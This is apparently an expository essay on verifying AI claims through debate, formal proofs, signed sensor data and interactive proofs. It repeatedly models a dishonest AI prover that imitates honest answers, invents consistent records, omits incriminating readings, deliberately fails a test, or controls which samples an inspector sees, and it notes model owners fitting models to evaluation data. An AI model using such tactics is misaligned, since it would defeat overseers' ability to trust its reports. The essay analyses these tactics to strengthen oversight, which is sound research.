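In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that the human-judgement oracle can settle. Alice gains the size of Bob's error if she has the direction right and loses it if she has it wrong. In earlier rounds, Bob's error is measured against his own later estimates instead of the oracle's answer.

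Suppose that Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of them false, and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten, the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1. Otherwise it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0,

so the obfuscation has earned her nothing. The general proof shows that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't reliably beat, with a limited amount of extra computing. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one.

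This puts honest provers at a disadvantage. Now suppose all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it. Bob can still say that exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. He then denies her conclusion completely while being off by only 0.1 on each subclaim, so she wins only 0.1 for showing that his denial is entirely wrong. With more subclaims, she would win even less.

The theorem rules this out by assuming stability. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε can change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. The argument above has ρ = 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast it with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, Bob has to lower the probability he gives each favourable study by an average of 1/4, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. Mathematical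 proofs tend to be unstable, because one bad step can invalidate the whole proof. They suggest that a proof checker such as Lean could handle those.

Only completeness depends on stability. Without stability, an honest prover may lose with a correct argument, but a dishonest one still can't expect to gain from a false argument. The honest prover must also know the answers to all her subclaims, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that the completeness proof requires her to estimate probabilities accurately so that she knows which subclaim to pursue. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 8 to the power q, where q is the number of subclaims in each round, so ten subclaims make that factor about a billion.

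The method first appeared in 2025 with an error in its main theorem. The error came from the definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the others. Three researchers who have since become coauthors found the error, and the July 2026 version uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

Better estimates don't give the judge any new facts, and the human-judgement oracle still decides the last round. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) accordingly lists "good human input" as a requirement separate from a solution to obfuscated arguments. The prover-estimator paper gives a software example in which a long dispute over a code change comes down to which version of a library is running on the production system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a human judge can quickly check this, which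 is true if the judge can log in to that system, but otherwise the judge has to rely on what the debaters say the version is.

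## Why a certificate is only as good as its premises

If the judge can't log in to the production system, more rounds of debate won't settle which library version is running, and neither will a valid proof that takes one debater's answer as a premise. A short argument about indistinguishable worlds shows why, and it applies to every way of questioning an AI.

### The argument for a single prover

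Let u and v be two worlds in which the overseer has the same evidence but needs to give different verdicts. For example, the overseer might have to decide whether a clinic's refrigerator had power all night. It did in u, but in v the power failed at midnight. The overseer questions a prover that knows whether the world is u or v. The overseer may ask any number of questions, choose them at random and demand a proof with every answer.

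1. In u, an honest prover answers truthfully and supplies the proofs.
2. In v, a dishonest prover sends exactly what the honest prover would have sent in u. This step assumes that the prover can send in one world whatever it could send in the other.
3. The overseer bases its questions and its verdict on its own evidence, its random choices and the prover's messages. All of these have the same probabilities in both worlds, so the verdict does too.

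If the overseer answers yes with probability a, it is wrong in u with probability 1 − a and wrong in v with probability a. The two error rates add up to

(1 − a) + a = 1,

so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. An overseer who accepts the honest prover's claim 99% of the time also accepts the false one 99% of the time. A stricter overseer who rejects 99% of the false claims rejects 99% of the true ones as well. It can't have both completeness and soundness, even with unlimited computing power.

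### The argument for two debaters

Suppose Alice always argues for yes and Bob for no, so Alice is the honest debater in u and Bob is the honest debater in v. Let A be Alice's honest strategy in u, and let B be Bob's honest strategy in v. Bob can also play B in u, where he is dishonest, and Alice can also play A in v, where she is dishonest.

| World | Right verdict | Alice's strategy | Bob's strategy |
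|---|---|---|---|
| u | yes | A, honestly | B, as an imitation |
| v | no | A, as an imitation | B, honestly |

The judge faces the same pair of strategies in both worlds, so each verdict has the same probability in both, and the error rates again add up to 1. Cross-examination doesn't help, because Bob's questions and Alice's answers are already part of the strategies A and B. In the four-bit circuit, for example, the debates on 1000 and 1010 were identical when the judge couldn't read x₃.

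This is consistent with the theorems about debate, where the judge can read the disputed bit or ask a trusted oracle the disputed question. The judge's evidence therefore differs between the two worlds before the verdict.

### Four assumptions

The argument needs all of the following to hold:

1. *The overseer's own observations are identical in the two worlds.* A spot check can end this if the overseer looks at a fact that the prover can't falsify.
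2. *Nothing ties the messages to the truth.* The prover's messages are then cheap talk. Hard evidence, which a prover can send only if it is true, removes this assumption.
3. *The prover's incentives do not reveal the world.* If a prover would lose more by lying in v than it could gain, its willingness to claim yes is itself informative.
4. *Nobody reads the prover's inner workings.* An AI that tracks the refrigerator's current is likely to be in a different internal state in u than in v, even if it sends the same words.

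Each of the four assumptions can fail in practice, and an overseer should look for remedies there. A longer explanation or a more capable judge doesn't make any of them fail, but either might still be worth having because it could help with missing computation.

### A valid proof about the refrigerator

Given the pharmacist's morning log, there is a 10% chance that the power failed overnight. The AI then reports that the power held. If it would send this report every night, whether or not the power failed, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the chance of a failure stays at 10%.

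The AI could attach a formal proof to its report. The proof might assume that the current never stopped, the thermostat was working and the insulation met its specification, and conclude that the vaccines never rose above 8°C. A proof checker would accept this proof even after a power failure, because the theorem is only that the vaccines stayed cold if the premises are true, which holds whether or not the power failed. The AI can send the same proof in both cases, so the proof doesn't change the odds either, however long it is.

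What the pharmacist gains from the proof is a lower bound. If Q stands for all the premises together and C for the conclusion, then

P(C) ≥ P(Q).

If a proof derives Q from n premises, each false with probability at most δ, then Q is true with probability at least 1 − nδ. Twenty premises that are each 99% certain therefore guarantee only an 80% chance that the conclusion is true. The proof has removed the risk of a mistake in the reasoning, which may have been large, and it gives the pharmacist a list of premises to check. But the pharmacist has to get the probabilities of those premises from somewhere else.

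A report from a more honest AI would be some evidence that the power held. If the AI admits half of the power failures and never invents one, its report that the power held has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 for a failure. That halves the odds of a failure to 1 to 18, or a probability of about 5%. This improvement depends on how the AI behaves on nights when the power fails, so the pharmacist would need evidence about that behaviour too.

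### Proofs about physical systems

Some researchers hope to control powerful AI with proofs, including proofs about machines and their effects on people. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) start from the fact that a program of about 300 lines can check a proof, however hard the proof was to find. They want AI systems to run as "proof-carrying code", which comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Hardware would run only such code, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would operate only when given a proof of safety.

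A proof that a drone will not injure anyone needs premises about air, batteries and people as well as code. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts these premises in a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

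"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit model. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and level 2 is a learned model that people can test against scientific ones. At level 3, experts audit the whole model. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 again has no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

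The indistinguishability argument doesn't apply to Level 5, because the overseer doesn't need to know which world it is in if a property holds in every world. A proof that a sorting program will put any list in order comes close to this. Questions about harm to people rarely have answers that hold so generally. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from data and allow cautiously for uncertainty.

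They also show how doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and the proof covers all n steps, the system meets its specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this is about 37%. To guarantee 99%, ε would have to be about 1 in 100,000. The proof can't supply ε, which has to come from observing the system and its surroundings.

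### Andrew Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that any guarantees these methods produce "will not be guarantees about the world itself", because they concern simplified models of it. For instance, engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but this gave no guarantee about the landing or about a defective transistor in the lander's computer. Dickson also holds that a proof about a physical system needs detailed and complete data on its initial conditions. Someone with a certificate for a DNA synthesis machine would still have to check whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes several of Dickson's objections and answers them.

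Dickson's demand for complete data on initial conditions is too strong, because a proof can rest on an incomplete model as long as everything in the model is true. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation. It might give only an upper limit on a temperature, for instance. In the cold room, the four readings of 4°C and the limit of 1°C of change per hour prove that the temperature stayed between 1°C and 7°C all day, without any data on air currents or the contents of the shelves. The proof still needs four correct readings and a correct limit on the rate of change, and that limit no longer holds if somebody props the door open.

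Overapproximation is logically sound, but it relies on limits that science has to establish, and it isn't clear that anyone can establish them in biology. The reply suggests that researchers could show that a virus can't infect people by checking whether any of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a human body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, as overapproximation usually rules out some safe cases. Zac Hatfield-Dodds is unconvinced by this kind of proposal and, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the biological knowledge it requires to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

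Defenders of the approach would also add a run-time monitor, which compares incoming observations with the model's predictions and switches to a safer backup system if they disagree. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called this an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That seems a fair complaint about the word "guarantee". A monitor makes sense when a guarantee depends on premises, but it can catch a false premise only if the error leads to an unusual sensor reading. A monitor on the pharmacist's log, for example, would never react, because the recorded temperature is 4°C every morning.

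Cryptographic methods can tie a certificate to the particular system its proof describes. According to the reply, people would still need to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

Dalrymple and colleagues and the later reply both point out that every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to a vague argument, but stating assumptions doesn't make them more likely to be true. They can also become outdated. Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), worried that a safety proof might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". For today's systems, a faulty sensor is probably a bigger worry.

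### Progress on proofs in 2025 and 2026

AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Work like this used to take experts years. Users can easily check which system the proof describes by comparing the file on their own computer with the file in the theorem. The proof still assumes that the processor executes each instruction as its manual describes.

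World models have not advanced at the same pace. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists models with formal guarantees as a research goal and says they are hard to build. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) warns that, for robots and other embodied AI, differences between the model and the real environment often break the guarantees. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn models whose error they can measure and that detect when events depart from the specification. Yu (2026) writes in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate prediction would not be enough, because errors in observation, memory or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions.

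The British research funder ARIA runs the largest programme mentioned here, Safeguarded AI. Its original plan was to show that frontier AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries. In an interview, ARIA (2025) described a shift from the control of physical systems towards a general toolkit that also covers software and hardware. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's director, Ammann, wrote in May 2026 that it had moved £18 million from training AI models to building such tools, and that its first applications would be in cybersecurity. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will need to audit carefully. Automated proof search would therefore ease the shortage of computation, but overseers would still have to check the premises.

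### The oracle problem

Blockchain developers ran into the same difficulty with smart contracts, which are programs that move money automatically when certain conditions are met. Many computers run the same contract and compare results, so no single party can cheat on the calculation. But a contract cannot observe anything outside the network, so it relies on a service that developers call an oracle to supply outside data. These oracles can be wrong, unlike the oracles of complexity theory, which are correct by definition.

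Suppose a drought insurance contract pays a farmer £5,000 if less than 50 millimetres of rain falls in June. 80 millimetres fall, but the oracle submits a figure of 40. Every computer on the network confirms that 40 is less than 50 and that the farmer should receive £5,000. The computers have run the program correctly, but the insurer loses £5,000 that it did not owe.

A cryptographic proof of the calculation has the same limit. It lets someone verify that y = F(x), where F is the program and x its input, without running F, but it doesn't show that x was true. Tegmark and Omohundro describe their "provable contracts" as generalising smart contracts to drones, laboratories and other physical equipment, so provable contracts would also have the oracle problem.

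The contract could use five oracles and take the middle figure. If each oracle is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, three or more will be wrong only about 0.12% of the time. This improvement disappears if all five copy their figures from one weather station, or if the farmer can bribe three of them.

### Signed data and matched quotations

Hard evidence can settle some of these questions because the prover can't produce it if the claim is false. Digital signatures are a common way to create such evidence. Suppose the clinic buys a logger that measures the temperature every hour and signs each reading with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the secret key would take an infeasible amount of computation. If the AI passes on a signed reading, it can't alter the number without invalidating the signature.

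This means the argument no longer holds for two debaters. If the power failed, Bob can show the judge a signed reading of 11°C from 3 a.m. If the power held, no such reading exists and Bob can't forge one. The judge, who needs only the public key, can therefore rule for Bob if he produces a validly signed reading above 8°C, and for Alice otherwise. This rule gives the right verdict in both worlds, provided that Bob has access to the readings and tries to win.

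A single AI that wanted to hide the failure could leave out the 3 a.m. reading, and every reading it did show would still be genuine. The pharmacist can guard against this by demanding all 24 readings, but only because the pharmacist knows how many there should be. Numbering the records consecutively would reveal a gap in the middle of the series, but not the existence of a second logger at the clinic that the AI never mentioned.

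A valid signature shows only that something with access to the secret key signed the number. The vaccines may have been at a different temperature. Somebody could have put an ice pack against the probe or moved the logger to another refrigerator, the sensor could be faulty, or a thief could have copied the key. Tegmark and Omohundro call for tamper detection that erases a device's keys when someone interferes with it, and for several sensors whose readings can be compared, since an attacker might hack a single camera. Erasing the keys helps if someone opens the logger, but not if they put an ice pack against the probe, because the logger is then still working correctly and signing an accurate measurement of the temperature beside the ice pack rather than that of the vaccines.

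Quotations raise similar problems. If a debater quotes a document and a program finds the same words in the original, the judge knows that the document contains them. But the debater might have taken "the vaccine remains effective after six hours at 25°C" from a sentence that begins "There is no evidence that". An opponent with the same document can quote the rest of the sentence, but quoting more won't help if the document itself is wrong.

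*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports on a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers who discussed how third parties can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. The methods they discussed included cryptographic proofs, physical sensors and repeating a company's computation. Ammann argues that anyone who receives a certificate from another organisation needs good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system in question.

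### When a consistent story is evidence

Detectives and auditors often treat a long, consistent account as evidence that it is true, because liars tend to contradict themselves. This seems to contradict the claim that a longer report adds nothing.

The objection holds for some liars. Suppose a person invents 50 details about the night in the clinic, and each has an independent 5% chance of contradicting something else in the story. The whole story is then consistent with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, while a true account is always consistent. Consistency is therefore about 13 times as likely in a true account as in an invented one, so finding it would reduce the chance of a power failure from 10% to less than 1%.

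An AI may not have this weakness. It could simulate an ordinary night and report the simulated readings, which would agree with one another as well as real ones do. A false story would then pass a consistency check as often as a true one, so consistency would have a likelihood ratio of 1. The argument about indistinguishable worlds relies on this ability, because the prover must send the same messages in both worlds. A less capable AI may lack it, so the overseer can learn something from consistency, but less as the AI gets better at making things up.

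Consistency with facts that the AI doesn't know is harder to fake. Suppose the pharmacist came in at one in the morning and held the refrigerator door open for several minutes, and the AI has no record of the visit. A real record of the refrigerator's current would show the compressor working harder shortly afterwards. An invented one probably wouldn't, because the AI wouldn't know to include this. The check only works if the pharmacist keeps the visit secret until the AI has handed over its record.

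An overseer can also question two AI systems separately and compare their answers. Agreement on many unpredictable details is strong evidence if the systems had no way to coordinate. Two copies of the same model are a poor choice for this, because they might invent the same story without communicating.

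## How much independent access an overseer needs

If an overseer sees none of the facts for itself, an AI that imitates an honest one well enough can pass any questioning. This is no longer true if the overseer has even a little trusted access, meaning that it can observe some of the facts in a way the AI can't falsify. Complexity theorists have worked out how much trusted access a verifier needs for many kinds of claim, and it is often far less than the verifier would need if it worked alone.

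### Spot checks on a tamper-proof recorder

Suppose the clinic's refrigerator has a tamper-proof recorder with one entry for each of the last 600 minutes, showing whether the power was on. The pharmacist can look up any entry, but each lookup takes some effort. The AI claims the power never failed, but it was off for 60 minutes.

An entry picked at random misses the outage 90% of the time, so k independent picks all miss it with probability 0.9ᵏ. That probability is about 5.2% for 28 picks and 4.7% for 29, so the pharmacist needs 29 picks to bring it below 5%.

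A critic, such as a second AI that knows about the outage and gains by exposing it, can name a minute when the power was off, which the pharmacist can confirm with one reading. The critic saves even more work when the outage is short. If the power was off for a single minute, the pharmacist would have to read 571 of the 600 entries at random to get the chance of missing it below 5%, but would still need only one reading to confirm the critic's tip. If the critic names no minute, the pharmacist has to trust that it would have reported an outage, whereas random readings don't depend on the critic.

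Ten readings taken 60 minutes apart would always catch an unbroken one-hour outage. Random readings are safer if the 60 minutes of outage could be scattered through the night, especially if someone who knows the reading schedule can choose when the power goes off.

### Reading a few positions of the input

The AI could also hand over a copy of all 600 entries. The pharmacist compares 29 random entries with the recorder, and if the copy is wrong in 60 places or more, this check has a more than 95% chance of finding a mismatch. If all 29 match, the pharmacist can use the copy to answer other questions, such as how many minutes the power was off in total. The answer will be wrong by fewer than 60 minutes, unless the check missed a copy with 60 or more errors. Chiesa and Gur (2017) note in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* that this method works for any property of an input. The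 number of entries to compare depends on the share of errors the verifier will tolerate, so 29 would also be enough for a recorder with six million entries if the verifier still tolerates errors in up to 10% of them.

However, the copy is as long as the input, and the verifier has to read all of it. Interactive proofs of proximity avoid this. *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (Aaronson, Gur and colleagues, 2023) describes a prover that sees all n entries of the input and a verifier that reads a few entries of its choice, without the prover knowing which. Completeness is the same as in other interactive proofs, but soundness covers a false claim only if the input is ε-far from making it true, meaning that more than a fraction ε of the entries would have to change.

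Aaronson and colleagues give such proofs for every problem in NC, roughly the problems that many processors can solve very quickly in parallel. If ε is at least 1/√n, the verifier reads about √n entries and exchanges about √n bits with the prover. For a million entries, that is about a thousand of each, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The verifier can read fewer entries if it exchanges more bits, but under a plausible cryptographic assumption, the product of the two numbers can't fall much below n for some problems.

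Except for trivial properties, the verifier also needs at least about 1/ε readings. A single prover hiding an outage won't point to it, so the verifier must find it by chance and can miss small falsehoods. A one-minute outage makes the AI's claim false, but the input is only 1/600 away from one that would make it true.

### Drawing samples from a distribution

An overseer often can't choose what to look at and only gets random examples. Suppose an AI runs a vaccine warehouse where every vial has a batch number between 1 and N, and the AI knows how many vials have each number. An inspector can pull vials at random and read their numbers, but the AI doesn't see which vials the inspector pulled. Chiesa and Gur, who introduced proofs for this setting, would call the AI a prover that knows the whole distribution and the inspector a verifier with samples.

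The inspector might want to know how many batch numbers are in use (the support size) or how evenly the vials are spread over them (which the entropy measures). Estimating either quantity without help is known to take about N/log N samples. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) proves that about √N are enough with the help of an untrusted prover. With a million possible batch numbers, the inspector would pull about a thousand vials instead of nearly a million, again ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The inspector and the AI exchange only two messages. No interactive proof for these quantities can use far fewer samples, even with more messages.

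Some one-sided claims take far fewer samples to check. Suppose the AI claims that at most half of the batch numbers are in use. It can list them, and the inspector can sample vials and check that their numbers are on the list. If at least 10% of the vials have numbers that aren't on the list, a sample of 29 will include one with a probability above 95%, as with the recorder. Without the list, the inspector would again need about N/log N samples. A list is less useful for showing that *at least* half of the numbers are in use, because the AI could pad it with numbers that appear on no vial, and sampling vials would never reveal this.

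A prover sometimes doesn't reduce the number of samples the inspector needs. Chiesa and Gur show that if the AI claims every batch number is equally common, the inspector needs about √N/ε² samples with or without a written proof, however long the proof is. A written proof can only help by indicating which of the distributions that fit the claim is the real one. Only the uniform distribution fits this claim, so the inspector could write the honest proof without the AI. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification of Statistical Properties* that the same argument covers conversations with one or several provers, since the inspector could play the honest provers' parts.

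The √N arises because small samples rarely contain repeats. Suppose all million numbers are equally common in one warehouse, while only 500,000 are in use in another. In a sample of 100 vials, the chance that any number appears twice is about 0.5% in the first warehouse and 1% in the second. The inspector will almost always see 100 different numbers in either case, so the two warehouses are nearly indistinguishable. With 5,000 vials, the inspector can expect about 12 matching pairs in the first warehouse and 25 in the second, which is enough to tell them apart.

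### Secret coin tosses

An inspector can do much better than √N on some claims by keeping a secret from the AI. Suppose the AI claims that no two consecutive batch numbers are in use, so that misreading a number by one never gives another valid batch. Chiesa and Gur's protocol for this property works as follows:

1. The inspector pulls a random vial, say number 4,182, and doesn't tell the AI.
2. The inspector secretly tosses a coin. On heads the number stays the same, and on tails the inspector adds one.
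3. The inspector sends the result to the AI and asks for the original number.
4. The inspector repeats this with more vials and rejects the claim if the AI gets any of them wrong.

Suppose the coin lands tails and the AI receives 4,183. The original was either 4,183 or 4,182. If the claim is true, only one of these is in use, so the AI always knows the answer. If both are in use and equally common, the AI can only guess and will be wrong half the time.

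Suppose there are a million equally common batch numbers and 20% of the vials belong to consecutive pairs. When the inspector pulls a vial from a pair, half the time the message is ambiguous, and otherwise it lies at one end and reveals the original. The AI therefore gets 20% × ½ × ½ = 5% of vials wrong, and testing 59 vials exposes the false claim with a probability above 95%. An inspector who pulled 59 vials without asking the AI would find both members of a pair only about once in 3,000 attempts.

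In this protocol, only the AI knows the stock, and only the inspector knows which vials it pulled and how the coin landed. If the AI could see the coin, it would subtract one whenever the coin landed tails and never make a mistake. Chiesa and Gur prove that this secrecy is essential. If the verifier's messages are only random bits that don't depend on its samples, the number of bits exchanged times the number of samples must be at least about √N for this property. For any property, that product must be at least about the number of samples the verifier would need alone.

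Complexity theorists had already used the same trick in the proof for graph non-isomorphism. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. A prover claims that two graphs differ in more than the names of their points. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles the names of its points, shows the prover the result and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from the names, the shuffled graph could have come from either, so the prover is right only half the time, and repeating the test soon exposes the false claim.

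In that example, the verifier can see both graphs and only lacks the time to compare them. Keeping its coin tosses secret is then convenient but not necessary, because Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that when the verifier can read the whole input, proofs with public coin tosses are essentially as powerful as proofs with secret ones. Chiesa and Gur showed that this is no longer true when the verifier has only samples.

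### A changed task and a privacy requirement

Canonne and colleagues found that a verifier can confirm that a distribution is *far* from uniform with a constant number of samples, however large N is. For example, the inspector can flip a coin in secret. On heads, the inspector sends the AI the number of a randomly pulled vial, and on tails a random number between 1 and a million. The AI then has to say how the coin landed. If only half of the numbers are in use, an AI that knows which ones will be right 75% of the time, because it makes mistakes only when the coin lands tails and the random number is one of those in use. If all the numbers are equally common, nobody can be right more than half the time on average. A hundred rounds, which use about 50 vials, are enough to distinguish 75% from 50%. Without the AI's help, an inspector with 100 vials could almost never tell these two warehouses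 apart.

With the changed task, an overseer can no longer confirm that a distribution *is* uniform. If the AI doesn't prove that the distribution is uneven, it may be uniform, or the AI may have failed the test on purpose to avoid revealing that it isn't. Canonne and colleagues have in mind buyers of data who want to know that a dataset contains something more interesting than noise, and for them the trade-off seems good. An overseer who has to confirm that nothing unusual is going on still needs about √N samples.

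The inspector's messages also nearly give away which vials it pulled, which would be a problem if the samples were patients' records. Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, therefore require the protocol to be differentially private, so that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any exchange by only a small factor. They prove that if this factor is as strict as about 1 + 1/√s for s samples, a change of roughly 1% for 10,000 samples, secret coins no longer help in protocols with one question and one reply. A message that depends so little on any one record would probably have been the same for a different sample. A prover that knows the distribution can then work out what the verifier was likely to send, so the verifier has no useful secret left. Secret coins help again when the privacy requirement is much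 looser. Du and colleagues withdrew some other claims, about private arguments of proximity, in a November 2026 revision.

### Checking a learned rule

PAC verification applies the same approach to machine learning. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. A prover offers a rule for predicting labels, such as whether a vial has spoiled. The verifier can draw labelled examples at random. The prover has its own source of examples, which may be better, for instance because it can choose which cases to have labelled. The verifier must either reject or end up with a rule h for which

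L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

L(h) is the share of cases that h gets wrong, and L(H) is the smallest share that any rule in an agreed class H can achieve. This must hold with high probability, even if a dishonest prover has unlimited computing power.

The verifier can measure L(h) by trying the rule on about 1/ε² random examples. L(H) is harder to measure, because a rule that is wrong 15% of the time might be the best in the class or a poor one. The prover can help by showing that no rule does much better. Suppose every allowed rule is a cut-off that predicts a vial has spoiled if it was warm for at least t hours, and the prover offers one that is wrong for 9% of vials. It also reports that 8% of all vials were warm for less than 5 hours and spoiled anyway, while another 8% were warm for more than 10 hours and didn't spoil. Any cut-off of 5 hours or more gets the entire first group wrong, and any lower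 cut-off gets the entire second group wrong. The best cut-off is therefore wrong for at least 8% of vials, and the verifier only has to check the two percentages.

For rules made of d such cut-offs side by side, Goldwasser and colleagues show that verifying takes about √d examples, compared with about d for learning. Their guarantee in this case is weaker, with 2L(H) in place of L(H). They also construct a class for which the verifier, even with a prover's help, needs as many examples as a learner, up to a logarithmic factor.

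Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, prove that the saving is at most quadratic in d, the VC dimension of a class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases that the class's rules can label in every possible way. Verification always takes at least about √d/ε² examples. The proof compares a world in which the labels are fair coin tosses with one in which they lean slightly towards a hidden pattern. The best rule is wrong half the time in the first world and slightly less often in the second, and the verifier needs that many examples to tell the two worlds apart. Mutreja and Shafer also give a protocol for rules that pick out a union of d intervals. The protocol meets the full guarantee and matches the √d in the lower bound. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, add a protocol for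 unions of rectangles in several dimensions.

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2024) shows that a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class if the honest prover has unlimited resources. This doesn't contradict the √d bound, which comes from labels that are partly random. The paper assumes that a fixed function determines each label, so the same case always gets the same one.

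Secret randomness is useful here too. In one of Goldwasser and colleagues' protocols, the verifier needs labels for cases of its own choosing but can only get random examples, so it asks the prover for the labels. It mixes in cases from its random examples, whose labels it already has. The prover can't tell which cases these are, so it risks being caught whenever it gives a false label.

A company could instead supply a cryptographic proof that it ran its training program correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a proof wouldn't protect a client from skewed training data, whereas PAC verification tests the finished rule on examples the client drew.

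### Samples and labels at different prices

In many AI evaluations, having experts judge an answer costs far more than collecting the question. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) therefore counts the two costs separately. Suppose a company claims that its model answers 90% of questions acceptably, and an auditor wants to catch exaggerations of 2 percentage points. In the simplest version of the audit, the auditor sends the company 2,500 new questions, and the company reports a pass or fail for each answer. The auditor checks that the reported pass rate matches the claim, then has its own experts judge some of the answers, chosen at random after the company has reported.

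If the company has overstated the average for these questions by 2 points, at least 50 of its 2,500 verdicts are false. Each random check has at least a 2% chance of finding a false one, so the auditor's experts can judge 149 answers instead of 2,500 and still have a more than 95% chance of exposing the company. If the gap between the claims to accept and those to reject is g, the auditor needs about 1/g² questions but only about 1/g judgements. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can reduce the number of questions, unless the true rate is close to 0 or 100%.

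Both numbers fall to about 1/g if a program generates the questions from random seeds. Neither side may pick the seeds to its advantage, so Couteau and colleagues suggest using a trusted third party or a public lottery result. But the auditor would then test the model on synthetic questions, which may differ from the ones users ask.

Experts also disagree with each other. If the company's experts and the auditor's differ by κ on average, Couteau and colleagues' protocol works only when the gap g is greater than 2κ, and the number of judgements it needs grows in proportion to g/(g − 2κ)². With a gap of 2 points, an average disagreement of half a point means the audit needs about four times as many judgements as it would if the experts agreed.

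### Samples that the prover cannot influence

All of these results assume that the prover can neither choose nor alter what the verifier sees. If the warehouse AI decides which vials go on the shelves the inspector can reach, it can fill those shelves with batches that have no neighbours. It will then answer every question correctly, even though consecutive numbers are in use elsewhere in the building. Likewise, the pharmacist cannot rely on 29 readings from the recorder if they arrive through a screen the AI controls.

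Couteau and colleagues assume that the auditor collects the questions after the model has finished training, and that the company doesn't change the model during the audit. Otherwise the company could train the model on the audit questions. They mention reported cases of model owners fitting their models to evaluation data.

Canonne and colleagues think it unrealistic that a customer would already have √N records from the dataset it wants to buy. A constant number seems more feasible, and they suggest the seller could provide a few trusted samples through a cryptographic commitment. The seller would publish a code that fixes every record without revealing it, and the customer would then pick which records to open. This stops the seller from changing records after learning which ones the customer picked, but the seller could still have invented the whole dataset beforehand, so somebody has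 to compare a few records with the patients, vials or machines they describe.

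## Debate experiments with hidden and with shared evidence

The theorems about debate assume ideal debaters and a judge that makes no mistake on the step it has to check. Experiments have used ordinary people or small language models as judges. Their results vary a good deal, partly because some judges lacked information and others lacked computation.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, distinguish three regimes:

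- *Information-asymmetric*: the debaters have evidence, usually a text, that the judge can't see.
- *Capability-asymmetric*: everyone sees the same evidence, but the judge is a weaker model.
- *Symmetric*: the judge has the same evidence and the same ability as the debaters.

A judge that can't see the text lacks information. A judge that is a weaker model than the debaters mostly lacks computation, though it usually also knows fewer facts. A symmetric judge is the same model as the debaters and sees the same evidence, so it has neither disadvantage, and the experiment tests whether a model can improve its own answers by arguing with itself.

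Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI consultant argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In most experiments they assign that answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time.

### Hidden images and hidden stories

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2018, with pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole picture and argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal single pixels. They couldn't lie about a pixel's value. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only the revealed pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from a debate.

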